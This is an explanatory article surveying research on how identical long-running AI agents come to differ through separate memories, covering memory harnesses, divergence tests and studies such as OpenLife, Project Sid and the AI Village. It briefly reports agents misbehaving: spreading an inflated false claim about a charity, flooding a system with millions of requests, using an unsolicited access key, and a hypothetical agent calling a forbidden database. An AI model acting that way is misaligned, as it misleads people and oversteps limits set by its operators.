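# Divergence of long-running AI agents that start identical but accumulate separate memories

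## What identical agents share and what can come to differ

A long-running AI agent is a program in which a language model works for days or weeks, acts through software tools, and keeps notes that it rereads later. An operator can start any number of identical agents from one model, each with the same instructions and no notes. They then encounter different users, files and chance events, so their notes come to differ. *Divergence* is the measured difference in behavior between agents that began identical. People disagree about how fundamental this difference is. Some hold that separate histories turn the copies into separate individuals, others that the copies remain one model with different notes, and still others that only further training of the model can set them apart permanently.

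Laboratories have a practical reason to care about divergence because they now run copies by the thousand. In October 2026, OpenAI and two partners, PerturbAI and Scripps Research, set thousands of agents to work in parallel on data from millions of brain cells (OpenAI, *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*). A security group at Anthropic had agents search for software vulnerabilities and review one another's findings, and the coordinated agents running its model Claude Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities. The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that such swarms will bring dramatic gains (*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, 2026). The gains depend partly on whether the copies think alike, since a thousand agents that all overlook the same explanation add very little to what one agent would find.

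### The agent loop

A language model is a fixed calculation. Training sets its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, and all copies of a model have the same weights. The model takes in a text, its *context*, and calculates probabilities for what comes next. A program then uses those probabilities to choose what comes next at random (*sampling*), so the same question can get different answers.

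Engineers turn a model into an agent by adding a *harness*, the software that supplies instructions, tools and memory and runs the model repeatedly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the computer the agent is working on, and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the full prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies with a final message.

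The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Codex sends the full history again with every request, so the agent's recent past is a document that keeps getting longer. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, so when the document passes a threshold, Codex *compacts* the conversation, replacing the history with a shorter list of items.

That gets an agent through one long session, but to carry anything into the next it needs *persistent memory*, records that outlive the conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, every session begins with a fresh context, into which the harness loads instructions written by people and notes the model wrote for itself earlier. OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, provides a template for the agent's instructions, *Default AGENTS.md*, which contains the line "You are a fresh instance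 each session; continuity lives in these files."

### Four ways for two copies to part

Two equations hold most of this. They simplify the ones that Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, uses to survey the field:

$$a_t \sim P(a \mid \theta, c, M_t, x_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $c$ for the standing instructions, including any *persona prompt* (a fixed description of a character). The memory $M_t$ is everything the agent carries from its past at step $t$ (its saved notes and the history of the current session), and $x_t$ is what it observes now, such as a user's message or a tool's output. In the first equation, the agent draws its action $a_t$ from a probability distribution that depends on those four things. The environment then returns feedback $o_t$, and the update rule $U$ turns the old memory into the new one. Du's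 version also has terms for the agent's goals and for reward, and it makes explicit that the model reads only a retrieved part of its memory, so a note that the harness never retrieves has no effect on behavior.

The agent partly runs $U$ itself. Du distinguishes harnesses that follow hard-coded rules ("summarize every so many turns"), those that let the model call memory operations as tools, and those with a trained policy for managing memory. Claude Code leaves the choice of what to save largely to the model, which is supposed to judge whether a fact would be useful in a future conversation. The agent's behavior therefore shapes its notes, which in turn shape its later behavior. Du points out that one bad entry can pollute the store for many steps.

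Now take two copies, A and B, with the same $\theta$, $c$ and $M_0$. Suppose they also receive the same observations and every random draw comes out the same. Then they take the same first action, write the same first note, and continue in step forever. If they part, the difference must have come in through one of these:

- *Sampling.* From the same distribution, A draws one action and B another.
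- *Observations.* A and B have different users, files or colleagues.
- *Memory.* In ordinary running, memory only carries forward differences that began with sampling or observations. It can be a starting point if somebody edits one agent's notes from outside.
- *Weights.* Someone trains one copy further, or trains the two on different data.

Most deployed agents never update their weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, writes the general case as $(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$, where $\theta_n$ is the model's weights, $s_n is whatever the harness retains, and $e_n$ is the experience. With frozen weights the result is $(\theta_n, s_{n+1})$, so all the learning is stored in $s$. The paper tested 17 combinations of harness and model, all with frozen weights.

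The routes also affect one another. An agent's action changes what it sees next, so one random draw in the first hour can lead to a different file, a different note and different work the next day. This is *path dependence*, in which early chance events change where a process ends up. The equations allow such effects to grow or fade, so experiments are needed to show which happens in real agents.

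They do settle what should count as a difference between *agents*. A and B may act differently just because they rolled the same die twice, or because they stood in different situations. Neither shows that the agents have become different. For that, the distributions themselves have to differ on the same observation:

$$P(a \mid \theta, c, M^A, x) \neq P(a \mid \theta, c, M^B, x)$$

To measure this, an experimenter has to stop both agents, give them the same $x$, and repeat the test enough times to average out random variation from sampling. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, using a simulated world in which fifty agents chatted on three social platforms. The harness saved each agent's complete state at eleven checkpoints over 65 hours. The researchers tested the saved copies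 outside the running world, so the tests added nothing to the running agents' memories.

The operator also chooses whether agents keep separate memories. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announces "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, rewrites memory between sessions, and pulls shared lessons across agents. In the notation above, $U$ then takes several agents' histories as input. Copies whose memories are updated this way can diverge less, at least in what they know.

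### What the notebook holds

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, divide memory into what lies inside the model (weights and temporary internal states) and what lies outside it (text records, searchable indexes and the like). The external part is easy to read, copy and delete, which is what makes most of the experiments on divergence possible. It comes in several kinds:

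- *Event notes* record particular experiences: a conversation, a failed command, something another agent did. The technical term is episodic memory. OpenClaw's template sets up one log file per day.
- *Facts and preferences* are what remains when the events fall away (semantic memory). Du's example is an agent whose user corrects a date format on three occasions, after which the agent notes that this user prefers day before month.
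- *Self-descriptions* tell the agent who it is and how it behaves. In OpenClaw a file with the name SOUL.md holds identity, tone and boundaries, and the agent may rewrite it.
- *Procedures* are methods for doing things (procedural memory), sometimes in the form of working code. A store of them is a *skill library*. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves each routine it has verified as a runnable program, together with a description by which to find it.

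When an agent writes a description of itself, it writes text that will condition its own next session. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks with no assigned task. One agent at first woke every five minutes through the night and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it picked the name sami and rewrote its SOUL file around a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". Masumori and colleagues read this as evidence that a crisis can reorganize how an agent describes itself, but not as proof of a stable identity.

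Notes also lose information over time, because rare details tend to drop out each time a harness summarizes a long history. Du calls this failure summarization drift. In Du's hypothetical example, an agent is told on its first day never to call the production database directly. The instruction is still there after the first summary but gone by the third, and the agent calls the database. Two copies could start with the same instruction and lose it at different times.

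### What may come to differ

"The agents became different" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

Differences in *topics and wording* are the easiest to detect. Masumori and colleagues converted their agents' writings into numerical vectors and measured how tightly each agent's texts clustered together and apart from the other agents' texts. In self-directed work, the separation rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above its starting level. In group chat, it stayed near zero throughout. The researchers say the measure tracks what each agent is concerned with and does, and does not show a stable personality. The six agents also ran on four different models, so they did not start out identical.

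An agent's *social role* is its place among other agents, such as whether it is often addressed or often starts conversations. In OpenLife, sami became the agent that others addressed most, while liv did most of the addressing. Roles can emerge even when agents start out the same. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) summarizes two studies by Takata, Masumori and Ikegami. In one, initially identical agents came to differ in behavior, emotion and measured personality through group communication. In the other, agents facing a classic social dilemma spontaneously split into roles. Because a role depends partly on the other agents, an agent may lose it when it moves to another group.

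*Habits* are regular ways of going about a task, such as running the tests before every change. *Skills* are things one copy can do and another can't, or does worse. *Dispositions* are more general tendencies, such as caution, candor or persistence, that should show up across many kinds of task. People usually have differences in disposition in mind when they speak of individuals, and these are the hardest to establish.

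Copies share the *errors* that their weights produce, but memory can add new errors to each copy or remove existing ones. In OpenLife, the agent liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent it. The agents responded by storing a trust level for each contact in memory.

### Four tests of a lasting difference

Suppose A and B do differ. Four tests help to establish how deep the difference goes.

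1. *Persistence.* Does the difference hold up when the experimenter measures it again later? Some differences are only stages that one agent reaches before the other. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) checks for this in groups of agents, where faster learners could look like specialists for a while. It finds both unequal learning speeds and a stable differentiation tied to particular agents.
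2. *Context reset.* Does the difference survive when the experimenter removes the agents' memory and history?
3. *Memory transplant.* If A receives B's memory, does A start to behave like B? Alisch and colleagues tried this on twenty pairs of agents with different persona prompts. The recipient moved about 60 percent of the way toward the donor. All twenty pairs used the same donor, and everything ran on one model in one world.
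4. *Unrelated tasks.* Does the difference appear in work that has nothing to do with the agent's past? An agent with notes on tax law will answer tax questions differently, which is hardly surprising. If it also plans a birthday party more cautiously, that's more interesting.

For exact copies with frozen weights, the equations already determine the outcome of a complete reset or transplant, so no experiment is needed. Restoring $M_0$ to both agents makes their distributions equal, and giving A all of B's memory makes A's distribution the same as B's. It remains open what happens after partial versions, such as a reset that clears the conversation but leaves the skill library, a transplant of the self-description alone, or a transplant into an agent with another persona.

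A *model swap* keeps an agent's memory and changes its weights, the reverse of a transplant. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) uses this design to separate the model that writes a memory from the model that reads it. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B took over the session history of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. The larger model's use of budget terms and its verification both fell nearly to the smaller model's levels. A swap can thus show how strongly inherited text influences a new model's behavior.

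### Two copies of a coding agent

This example and its numbers are invented, but it is based on how Claude Code stores its notes. Copies A and B have the same weights and instructions and no notes. In 100 runs on a sample bug, each copy writes a test before the fix 50 times.

A works on a payments system. On the first day it happens to write the test first, the reviewer approves, and A saves a note that this reviewer likes tests up front. B joins a team building a browser game. It also happens to write tests on the first day, but the user complains that there is nothing on the screen yet, and B saves a note to get something running before anything else. The harness loads each agent's note at the start of every later session, which makes the matching behavior more likely. The users keep confirming that behavior, and the agents word their notes more firmly. A month later A writes the test first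 in 95 runs out of 100, and B does so in 10.

Both copies sampled the same action on that first day, but they diverged because their users reacted differently. If A had sampled the other action, its note might never have existed. The weights never changed.

If the gap is still there after another month, it passes the persistence test. Deleting both sets of notes and starting new sessions returns both agents to 50 on the sample bug. On the payments system itself, however, A may well keep writing tests, because the project folder now contains hundreds of tests from its earlier sessions, and A reads them as it works. The difference is now in the environment, which a memory reset doesn't change.

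Replacing all of B's notes with A's would turn B into A. Moving only the sentence about the reviewer would be more informative. If B jumps from 10 to 95, that sentence accounts for the whole habit. If B only reaches 40, something else accounts for the rest, perhaps B's own remaining notes, which still discourage the habit.

For the unrelated task, the experimenter might ask both copies for a script that renames holiday photos. But Claude Code keeps a separate memory folder for each project, so in a new project neither agent would load its old notes and both would be back at 50. The experimenter has to point the memory setting at the old folders first, or the test will show no difference between A and B however much their notes have diverged.

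## The view that separate histories make separate individuals

The two coding agents came to differ because different things happened to them and each kept notes on its own experiences. Some researchers think individuality takes little more than that. They argue that interaction and memory will produce a character in an agent without anyone having to write one.

The fullest version of this view comes from a group of artificial-life researchers at the University of Tokyo. Their field studies lifelike processes in software and machines, and it defines agents broadly. Ikegami (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in LLM Agents*, counts robots and software programs alongside organisms. In 2023 Ikegami proposed the *community first* theory, based on studies of animal communities. It holds that animals gather first and develop individual differences within the group, whereas people usually imagine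 that individuals exist first and then form a group. *Evolution of Community Complexity*, the announcement of a journal issue on the idea, calls this "a second level of individuation". *Community First Theory* (2026) presents the theory as an account of how collective organization generates diversity among individuals.

Language models are well suited to testing the theory because copies of a model start out identical. Earlier simulated societies didn't use identical agents. In Generative Agents, a simulated town from 2023, every resident had a written personality from the start, so the differences among the residents are weak evidence for the theory. The Tokyo group gave its agents no written personality and observed what developed.

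The view can mean only that agents that start alike come to differ without anyone assigning the differences, which several experiments support. The word "individual" suggests a stronger claim, that each agent develops a lasting character of its own that carries over from one situation to another. There is much less evidence for this claim.

### Ten agents on an empty grid

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) put ten agents on an empty 50-by-50 grid and gave them no task. An agent that walked off one edge came back on the opposite one. All ten ran on Llama 2, a small open model that Meta released in 2023. They had no memories or personalities, and differed only in their names (Agent0 to Agent9) and their random starting squares.

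A run lasted 100 steps, and in each step the harness called the model three times per agent:

1. The agent wrote a message, which went to every agent within five squares.
2. It wrote a memory, a summary of its situation based on its previous summary and the messages that had just arrived. The new summary replaced the old one.
3. It chose a move from that memory: one square in any of four directions, or stay.

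An agent's only record of its past was therefore a text of at most 256 tokens (under about 200 words), which the agent rewrote a hundred times.

The first measure was behavior. All the agents moved mostly up or to the right, but they differed in how often they stayed put. Agents 3 and 7 never did, while agents 5 and 8 did so only after joining a group. Takata and colleagues conclude that meeting others makes an agent more likely to stop. Agent 9 was unusual because it was with other agents only in the first step but kept stopping for the rest of the run.

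The researchers also compared the agents' texts by converting each memory and message into a numerical vector and plotting the vectors. The memories spread out widely across agents, while the messages clustered around a few topics. Agents in a group received one another's messages but did not read one another's memories. Groups also came to share invented features of the empty grid, such as a cave, a hill or some peculiar trees, after one agent mentioned them and its neighbors repeated them. By step 100, agent 0's memory described an alliance of ten agents with rotating leadership, looking for a hidden treasure.

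A separate model rated the wording of each message for joy, fear, anger, sadness, love and surprise. Joy dominated throughout. In one group, joy ratings fell and fear ratings rose at the same moments for agents 0 and 1, but ratings in another group didn't shift together like this.

In the best-known result, the agents' personality types diverged. Each agent answered the 93 questions of the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into sixteen four-letter types, with E for extraversion or I for introversion as the first letter. Before the run, nine agents were INFJs and one was an INTJ. Afterwards there were four ISTJs, three ENTJs, and one each of ESFJ, ESTJ and ISFJ. Takata and colleagues see leader-like and follower-like characters in these results, and suggest that the agents had taken up different roles.

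A change in those letters is weak evidence of a changed character. On three of the four scales the agents had started near the middle, so a few changed answers were enough to flip a letter. Agent 9 also got a different type before anything had happened to it, when only its name and starting square set it apart.

The most informative part of the study varied how far messages traveled, from 0 squares, where agents heard no one, to 25, where they heard everyone, with ten runs at each distance. Agents that could exchange messages developed more personality types than isolated ones, which favors the community-first idea. But ENTJ was the most common final type at every distance, including zero. Isolated agents apparently also moved away from INFJ, and many became ENTJ. Some of the apparent personal development may simply result from Llama 2 summarizing itself a hundred times.

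Individuality did not increase steadily with more contact either. Agents rarely stayed put when the message range was zero. They often did once messages could travel, but less often when messages traveled very far. The agents had begun to use new hashtags as group slogans, but hardly any appeared when every agent received every message. As the range grew, the agents discussed more topics overall, but those on the same topic expressed themselves more alike.

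The journal version, *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions* (2024), adds that the agents differentiated through interaction, "rather than a sensitivity to initial conditions". The experiment can't establish this, because that would take repeated runs from the same starting state, like those Alisch and colleagues later carried out with a larger society.

### Village trades and a crowded bar

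Around the same time, the company Altera reported a more practical difference in *Project Sid* (2024). It placed 30 agents in a Minecraft village for 20 minutes. They had the same personality, the same knowledge of where the farm and the mine were, and the same goal of surviving together and creating an efficient village. Every five to ten seconds, each agent set itself a new social goal, based partly on what it believed the others were trying to do.

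The agents divided into farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and mostly kept to their roles. When Altera removed the part of the harness that builds profiles of other agents, the agents' roles became alike and no longer lasted. A natural explanation is that an agent has to know that others are already farming before it has a reason to do something else. Scouts and strategists appeared only in villages with a military goal, and curators and collectors appeared only in artistic villages.

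Altera had another model, GPT-4o, infer each agent's role from its recent goals. Some consistency is to be expected, since agents can see their social goals when they form intentions. Their actions are a better check, and they matched the roles: farmers gathered seeds, guards built fences, and most actions belonged largely to one role. But 20 minutes is short, and Altera did not test whether a farmer would keep farming if moved to a village full of farmers.

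Both studies used models that are now several generations old. The Tokyo group followed up with a stronger model and longer runs. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside, and only those inside could tell. The agents started without memories, and nobody told them to go in.

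Over 1,000 steps, the agents sent three kinds of messages. They sent invitations on the way to the bar, talked of waiting when outside it, and expressed enthusiasm when inside. The same agent sent all three kinds at different times, so the messages reflected its location. The memories again stayed more individual. In one run, Agent 18 repeatedly left the crowded bar to make room for others. Takata and colleagues describe this as an altruistic role that nobody had programmed. The case is striking, but with 20 agents and many steps, some agent will usually stand out. To show that the altruism belonged to Agent 18, researchers would have to put it in a new situation, or give its memory to another agent and see whether that agent became altruistic too.

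Across ten runs, agents that stayed after the bar filled up had already spent more time inside than those that left. Their history could explain this, if time in the bar made them more attached to it. But they could equally have spent more time there because they were already inclined to stay.

### Six agents with files about themselves

OpenLife took the idea out of simulation. The six agents that Masumori and colleagues ran on the open internet in spring 2026 used four different models:

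| Model | Agents |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | sami, uro |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | liv, ne |
| GPT-5.4 | me |
| Gemma 4 26B | nyx |

Their memory held far more than a single paragraph. The harness stored short statements about events, facts, methods and identity in a network, and a language model judged from their meaning how they were related. After ten weeks, the main part of sami's network held 2,690 items and 10,210 links. Background processes condensed this material into a few files that the agent wrote for itself. One file covered how to act (POLICY), and others covered who it is (SOUL and IDENTITY). Another process looked for patterns in the memory and proposed changes to the self-description, so an agent's past behavior could become part of the description of itself that it read on waking.

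The agents also had to pay their own running costs. Each began with $600 and would stop operating if the money ran out. None earned enough to continue, so from May 9 the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. In June a stranger bought sami's book of essays for $5, the first income any of them had earned unprompted.

Masumori and colleagues asked whether such agents become "genuine individuals rather than interchangeable instances of one model". They answered with a *silhouette score*, a standard measure of how well a set of points falls into groups. It works like this:

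1. Take the texts that the agents produced on their own initiative, with no incoming message to answer.
2. Use an embedding model to turn each text into a point, here a list of 768 numbers. Texts with similar content get nearby points.
3. For one text, calculate $a$, its average distance from the other texts by the same agent.
4. Calculate its average distance from the texts of each other agent in turn, and call the smallest of these averages $b$.
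5. Combine the two:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

6. Average $s$ over all the texts. The researchers did this for successive six-day periods and controlled for the number of texts, so that a quieter period would not distort the trend.

Suppose a text by sami is on average 0.40 away from sami's other texts and 0.50 away from those of the closest other agent. Its score is the difference, 0.10, divided by 0.50, or 0.2. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated. A score of zero means an agent's texts are no closer to each other than to another agent's, and a negative score means they are closer to the other agent's.

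This measure of separation rose during the spring in self-directed work but stayed near zero in group chat. The contrast resembles the Tokyo group's earlier finding that private memories differ while public messages converge.

### Whether the OpenLife score shows copies separating

The question was about instances of one model, but the score covers agents running on four different models. Masumori and colleagues do not report the score separately for sami and uro or for liv and ne, the only pairs that share a model, so it cannot be used to answer the question directly.

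The overall score can be clearly positive even when no copy has separated from its twin. Suppose that sami and uro write indistinguishable texts, and so do liv and ne. For each of those four, the closest other agent is its twin, so $b$ equals $a$ and the score is zero. If me and nyx, which have no twin, each score 0.3, and all six agents write equally often, the overall score is 0.1.

A model's general style can't explain the rise by itself. The agents also ran on different models in early April, when the score was near zero, and in group chat, where it stayed near zero. Something changed between April and May, and accumulated experience is one possible cause.

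The researchers' changes to the system could also explain the rise in the score. The original instructions described each agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals and required it to stay silent unless somebody addressed it. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed these instructions and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. They also merged each agent's separate conversations into one record and changed the labels from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other". Later they reworked what the agents perceived and added new processes, sometimes at the agents' request. Self-initiated activity rose steeply after the April changes. An agent with more freedom has more chances to follow its interests, and different models may have different interests. The score would then rise even if the agents' histories had not changed them.

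Even if the embedding cleanly separated the two agents in a pair, the difference would mainly be in subject matter, because the embedding reflects content. An agent that composes music all week writes about music, but it may be just as cautious or candid as the copy that writes essays.

Two agents on the same Claude model produced different work, as the separate-histories view predicts. Sami wrote a blog, essays and a small game, while uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music. The comparison is only suggestive, because uro joined after sami, in a system that kept changing, so they did not start out identical. The agents could also come across the project's description of them as artificial life, and several discussed the research, so some of their writing about themselves may echo what they had read.

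Masumori and colleagues call the project a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. It shows that agents with persistent memory can settle into distinct lines of work over weeks. It includes two interesting pairs of agents that are copies of the same model, but it does not measure how much the agents in each pair diverged.

### Character from memory files in the AI Village

The AI Village provides a longer record of agents that manage their own memories. The research group AI Digest started it in April 2025 with four agents, which each had their own computer and shared a group chat. By the time Kozobarich described it in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it had grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day on goals such as running a merchandise store or reducing global poverty. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file.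 When the file gets too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary.

Tekofsky, in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, argues that keeping memories shapes an agent's character, because what the agent chooses to record, and how it words it, becomes part of its next prompt. A Gemini agent there kept misclicking buttons and recording each miss as a fault in the computer. After 37 such notes, it took the next misclick for a fault as well. When a person explained that the interface was fine, the explanation added one note against 38 that blamed the computer. Tekofsky reports that a discouraged Gemini gave up on its email, while a Gemini that saw itself as a plucky hero battling bugs might eventually answer. Both are the same model, so here the self-description affects what the agent gets done.

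Adam Binksmith, a co-founder of AI Digest, likewise told Shaastra in *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) that the memory documents give a glimpse of the agents' "personalities", because each agent tracks different aspects of its day. But the Village's agents mostly run on different models, and Tekofsky's own portraits largely follow model family, describing Claudes as earnest and hard-working and OpenAI models as loving spreadsheets. An agent's unusual diary may therefore come from its history or from its model.

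AI Digest sometimes starts side villages with empty memories, which lets it compare long-running agents with fresh copies. In Thing of Things' interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky recalls asking fresh agents to open a Twitter account. All the Claudes failed, some because they objected on ethical grounds and others because of a test meant to keep bots out. The long-running agents sometimes lack objections that fresh ones have, and Tekofsky isn't sure why. Memory may have changed what they are willing to do, but staff had helped the long-running agents set up their accounts, so the two groups did not face the same situation.

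The same interview contains a case that counts against this view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 are different models and had separate memories, but when AI Digest asked them to start blogs, their first essays had the same title and were both about wondering whether one is conscious.

Interaction can also make agents more alike, which complicates the community-first story. During the poverty project, a charity politely turned down a tool that the agents had built. One agent noted that the charity had reviewed the tool and thanked them. The others repeated this, and the claim grew with each round of emails until, as Kozobarich reports, the agents were telling people that the charity used the tool to check over 100 million potential beneficiaries. A small misreading like this can set one agent apart if it stays in a private file, but here it spread to the whole group and left the agents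 with the same false memory of what had happened.

### Whether memory alone can create specialists

*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* criticizes the Tokyo studies, though its position is close to theirs. It argues that they observe individuality emerging but don't make the mechanism explicit, so nobody can switch the mechanism off and see what changes. It also questions whether written notes are enough, because an agent can record a lesson without changing how it tends to behave.

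The proposed remedy is to give each agent a table of probabilities for moving between states such as calm, alert, impulsive and pessimistic. All agents start with the same table. After each action, the agent reflects on what it did, and the harness turns the reflection into a small change to the table. In 30 runs of a simulation without a language model, identical agents developed distinct and stable tables, while matched controls did not. This shows that the feedback rule can amplify small differences, but not that ordinary agents do so. The table is also a kind of memory, since it lies outside the model's weights, so the disagreement is about which form of memory can hold an agent's character.

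In *Cognitive Cells*, Ferreira (2026) turns the wider view into the testable hypothesis that diverging memories alone can produce a stable division of labor. A *cognitive cell* is a small language model with frozen weights, a limited memory and a channel for messages. Ferreira keeps this unit fixed and varies only how many copies there are and how they connect.

Ferreira compares this to symmetry breaking in physics, where a system with no preferred direction settles into one. At first, any cell could take any role. Small differences in memory then make one cell slightly more likely to take a particular role. Performing that role adds to the cell's memory, and the roles gradually become fixed. Ferreira expects this to happen only when population size and pressure from the task together pass some threshold.

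The hypothesis makes three predictions:

- Stable roles appear among cells with identical weights and different memories.
- The resulting group performs better than any group of the same size whose members are all alike.
- The group as a whole covers more roles than any single cell can express.

The third prediction needs care because a cell that received another cell's complete memory would have the same probabilities of acting as that cell in any given situation, though single actions could still differ by chance. Each cell can therefore in principle play every role in turn. The group's advantage must come from the limit on memory, which prevents one cell from holding everything at once.

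*Project Sid* fits the first prediction because its identical villagers took up lasting roles. But they also stood in different places and saw different things, and Altera did not compare the village's performance with a village without roles. Ferreira's own experiments, on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, cover voting, communication and memory limits and do not test this hypothesis.

A clear refutation would be a population whose memories diverge while its members remain interchangeable, with no lasting roles at any tested size or level of pressure. Roles that appear without improving performance would refute the second prediction. If roles persisted after an experimenter gave every cell the same memory, something other than memory would be maintaining them, such as each cell's position in the network. But Ferreira does not say where the threshold lies, so a defender could answer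 any negative result by asking for a larger population or a harder task. To make the test decisive, an experimenter would have to commit to a range of sizes and tasks in advance.

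## The view that copies remain one model with different notes

Skeptics of machine individuality expect roughly the outcome that would refute Ferreira, in which memories diverge but the agents stay interchangeable. They think the weights settle most of what an agent does, such as how it starts a task, what it considers worth making and how it treats a rival. Memory adds facts and topics. Two copies with different pasts know different things, but when they face the same situation they usually choose alike. In the earlier notation,

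$$P(a \mid \theta, c, M^A, x) \approx P(a \mid \theta, c, M^B, x)$$

for nearly every situation $x$ that the notes don't directly concern. Skeptics can therefore accept that sami wrote essays while uro composed music, since that is a difference in subject matter.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which calls individual agents "low variance", meaning that they often act the same where different people would do many different things. Agents differ only in context, harness and model, so when all three match, they take very similar actions, even if they could do almost anything.

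### Copies that chose alike

In an early version of an experiment in which agents built a computer game together, 30 agents on the same model came online at once, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic also asked a swarm of agents to each make something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by calculating the paths of light, or a self-hosting compiler, which can translate its own source code into a runnable program. The agents could talk to one another, but they still crowded into the same projects and ran into similar failures.

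Other agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. The agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, which reduced their total reward.

Shared habits become wasteful when copies compete for something scarce. In another experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

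Most of these agents had only just started, though, so they still shared the same probabilities of making each choice, and the cases mainly show that those probabilities were concentrated on a few options. Programmers name a branch early in a project, so that experiment shows little about whether the same 30 agents would still agree in week ten, after each had kept its own notes. The prisoner's dilemma ran over several rounds, but the players' only history was the game itself. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different backgrounds, and the agents in its vulnerability search learned to specialize as they worked. It still expects many agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

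### Fifty answers to one question

Asking one model the same question many times is a simpler way to see how alike copies are at the start. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked each of 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times per question. They turned the answers into vectors and measured the similarity of each pair, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and values near 0 mean the texts are unrelated. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers from the whole collection. With min-p, a sampling rule meant to increase variety, 61.2 percent of pairs still scored above 0.8.

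The comparison with random pairs is too easy, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Any two answers to one question share a topic, a rough length and a tone, so their vectors are similar even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers grouped answers by idea. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

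So some repetition is real, but much less than the original comparison suggested. Schaeffer and colleagues still found an average within-model similarity of 0.805 in a more recent set of 15 models. They point out that nobody has asked a matched group of people the same questions. Rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of the models' metaphors for time, but people have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus.

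Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoids vectors altogether by asking for single words. Each of 105 models got prompts such as "Name a tree" up to eight times, each time in a fresh conversation, and most models answered all 96 prompts. Counting exact matches shows how often a model repeats itself:

| Model | Average number of different answers in eight tries |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2 |
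| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.6 |
| Phi-4 | 5.0 |

The big laboratories' assistants are thus often narrow, but language models don't have to be that narrow. The census also shows why an odd preference is poor evidence that an agent is a distinct individual. When asked to name a cheese, Claude Fable 5 chose gouda all eight times, which is unusual among models. Someone who met only one agent running on that model might take gouda for its personal taste, but every fresh copy would probably give the same answer.

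### Why sampling again changes so little

Suppose a model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$. Two copies that sample independently then agree with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

Two copies that choose independently among ten equally likely answers agree 10 percent of the time. If one answer has a probability of 90 percent for both copies, they agree at least 81 percent of the time. Training pushes models toward the second case.

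Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. This produces a *base model*, which continues documents but makes a poor assistant. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three stages. The model imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning), learns from pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimization), and practices on scored tasks (reinforcement learning).

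Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the effect with a *branching factor*, the effective number of plausible next tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step:

$$B = \exp(\bar H)$$

Here $\bar H$ is the average entropy per token, a standard measure of uncertainty. A model that chose every token from twelve equally likely options would have a branching factor of $B = 12$. Post-training cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its earlier value overall, and at the start of an answer sometimes from 12 to 1.2. Narrowing matters most at the start because the opening words often commit the model to one kind of answer. The branching factor tended to fall further as an answer went on, since each sentence constrains the next.

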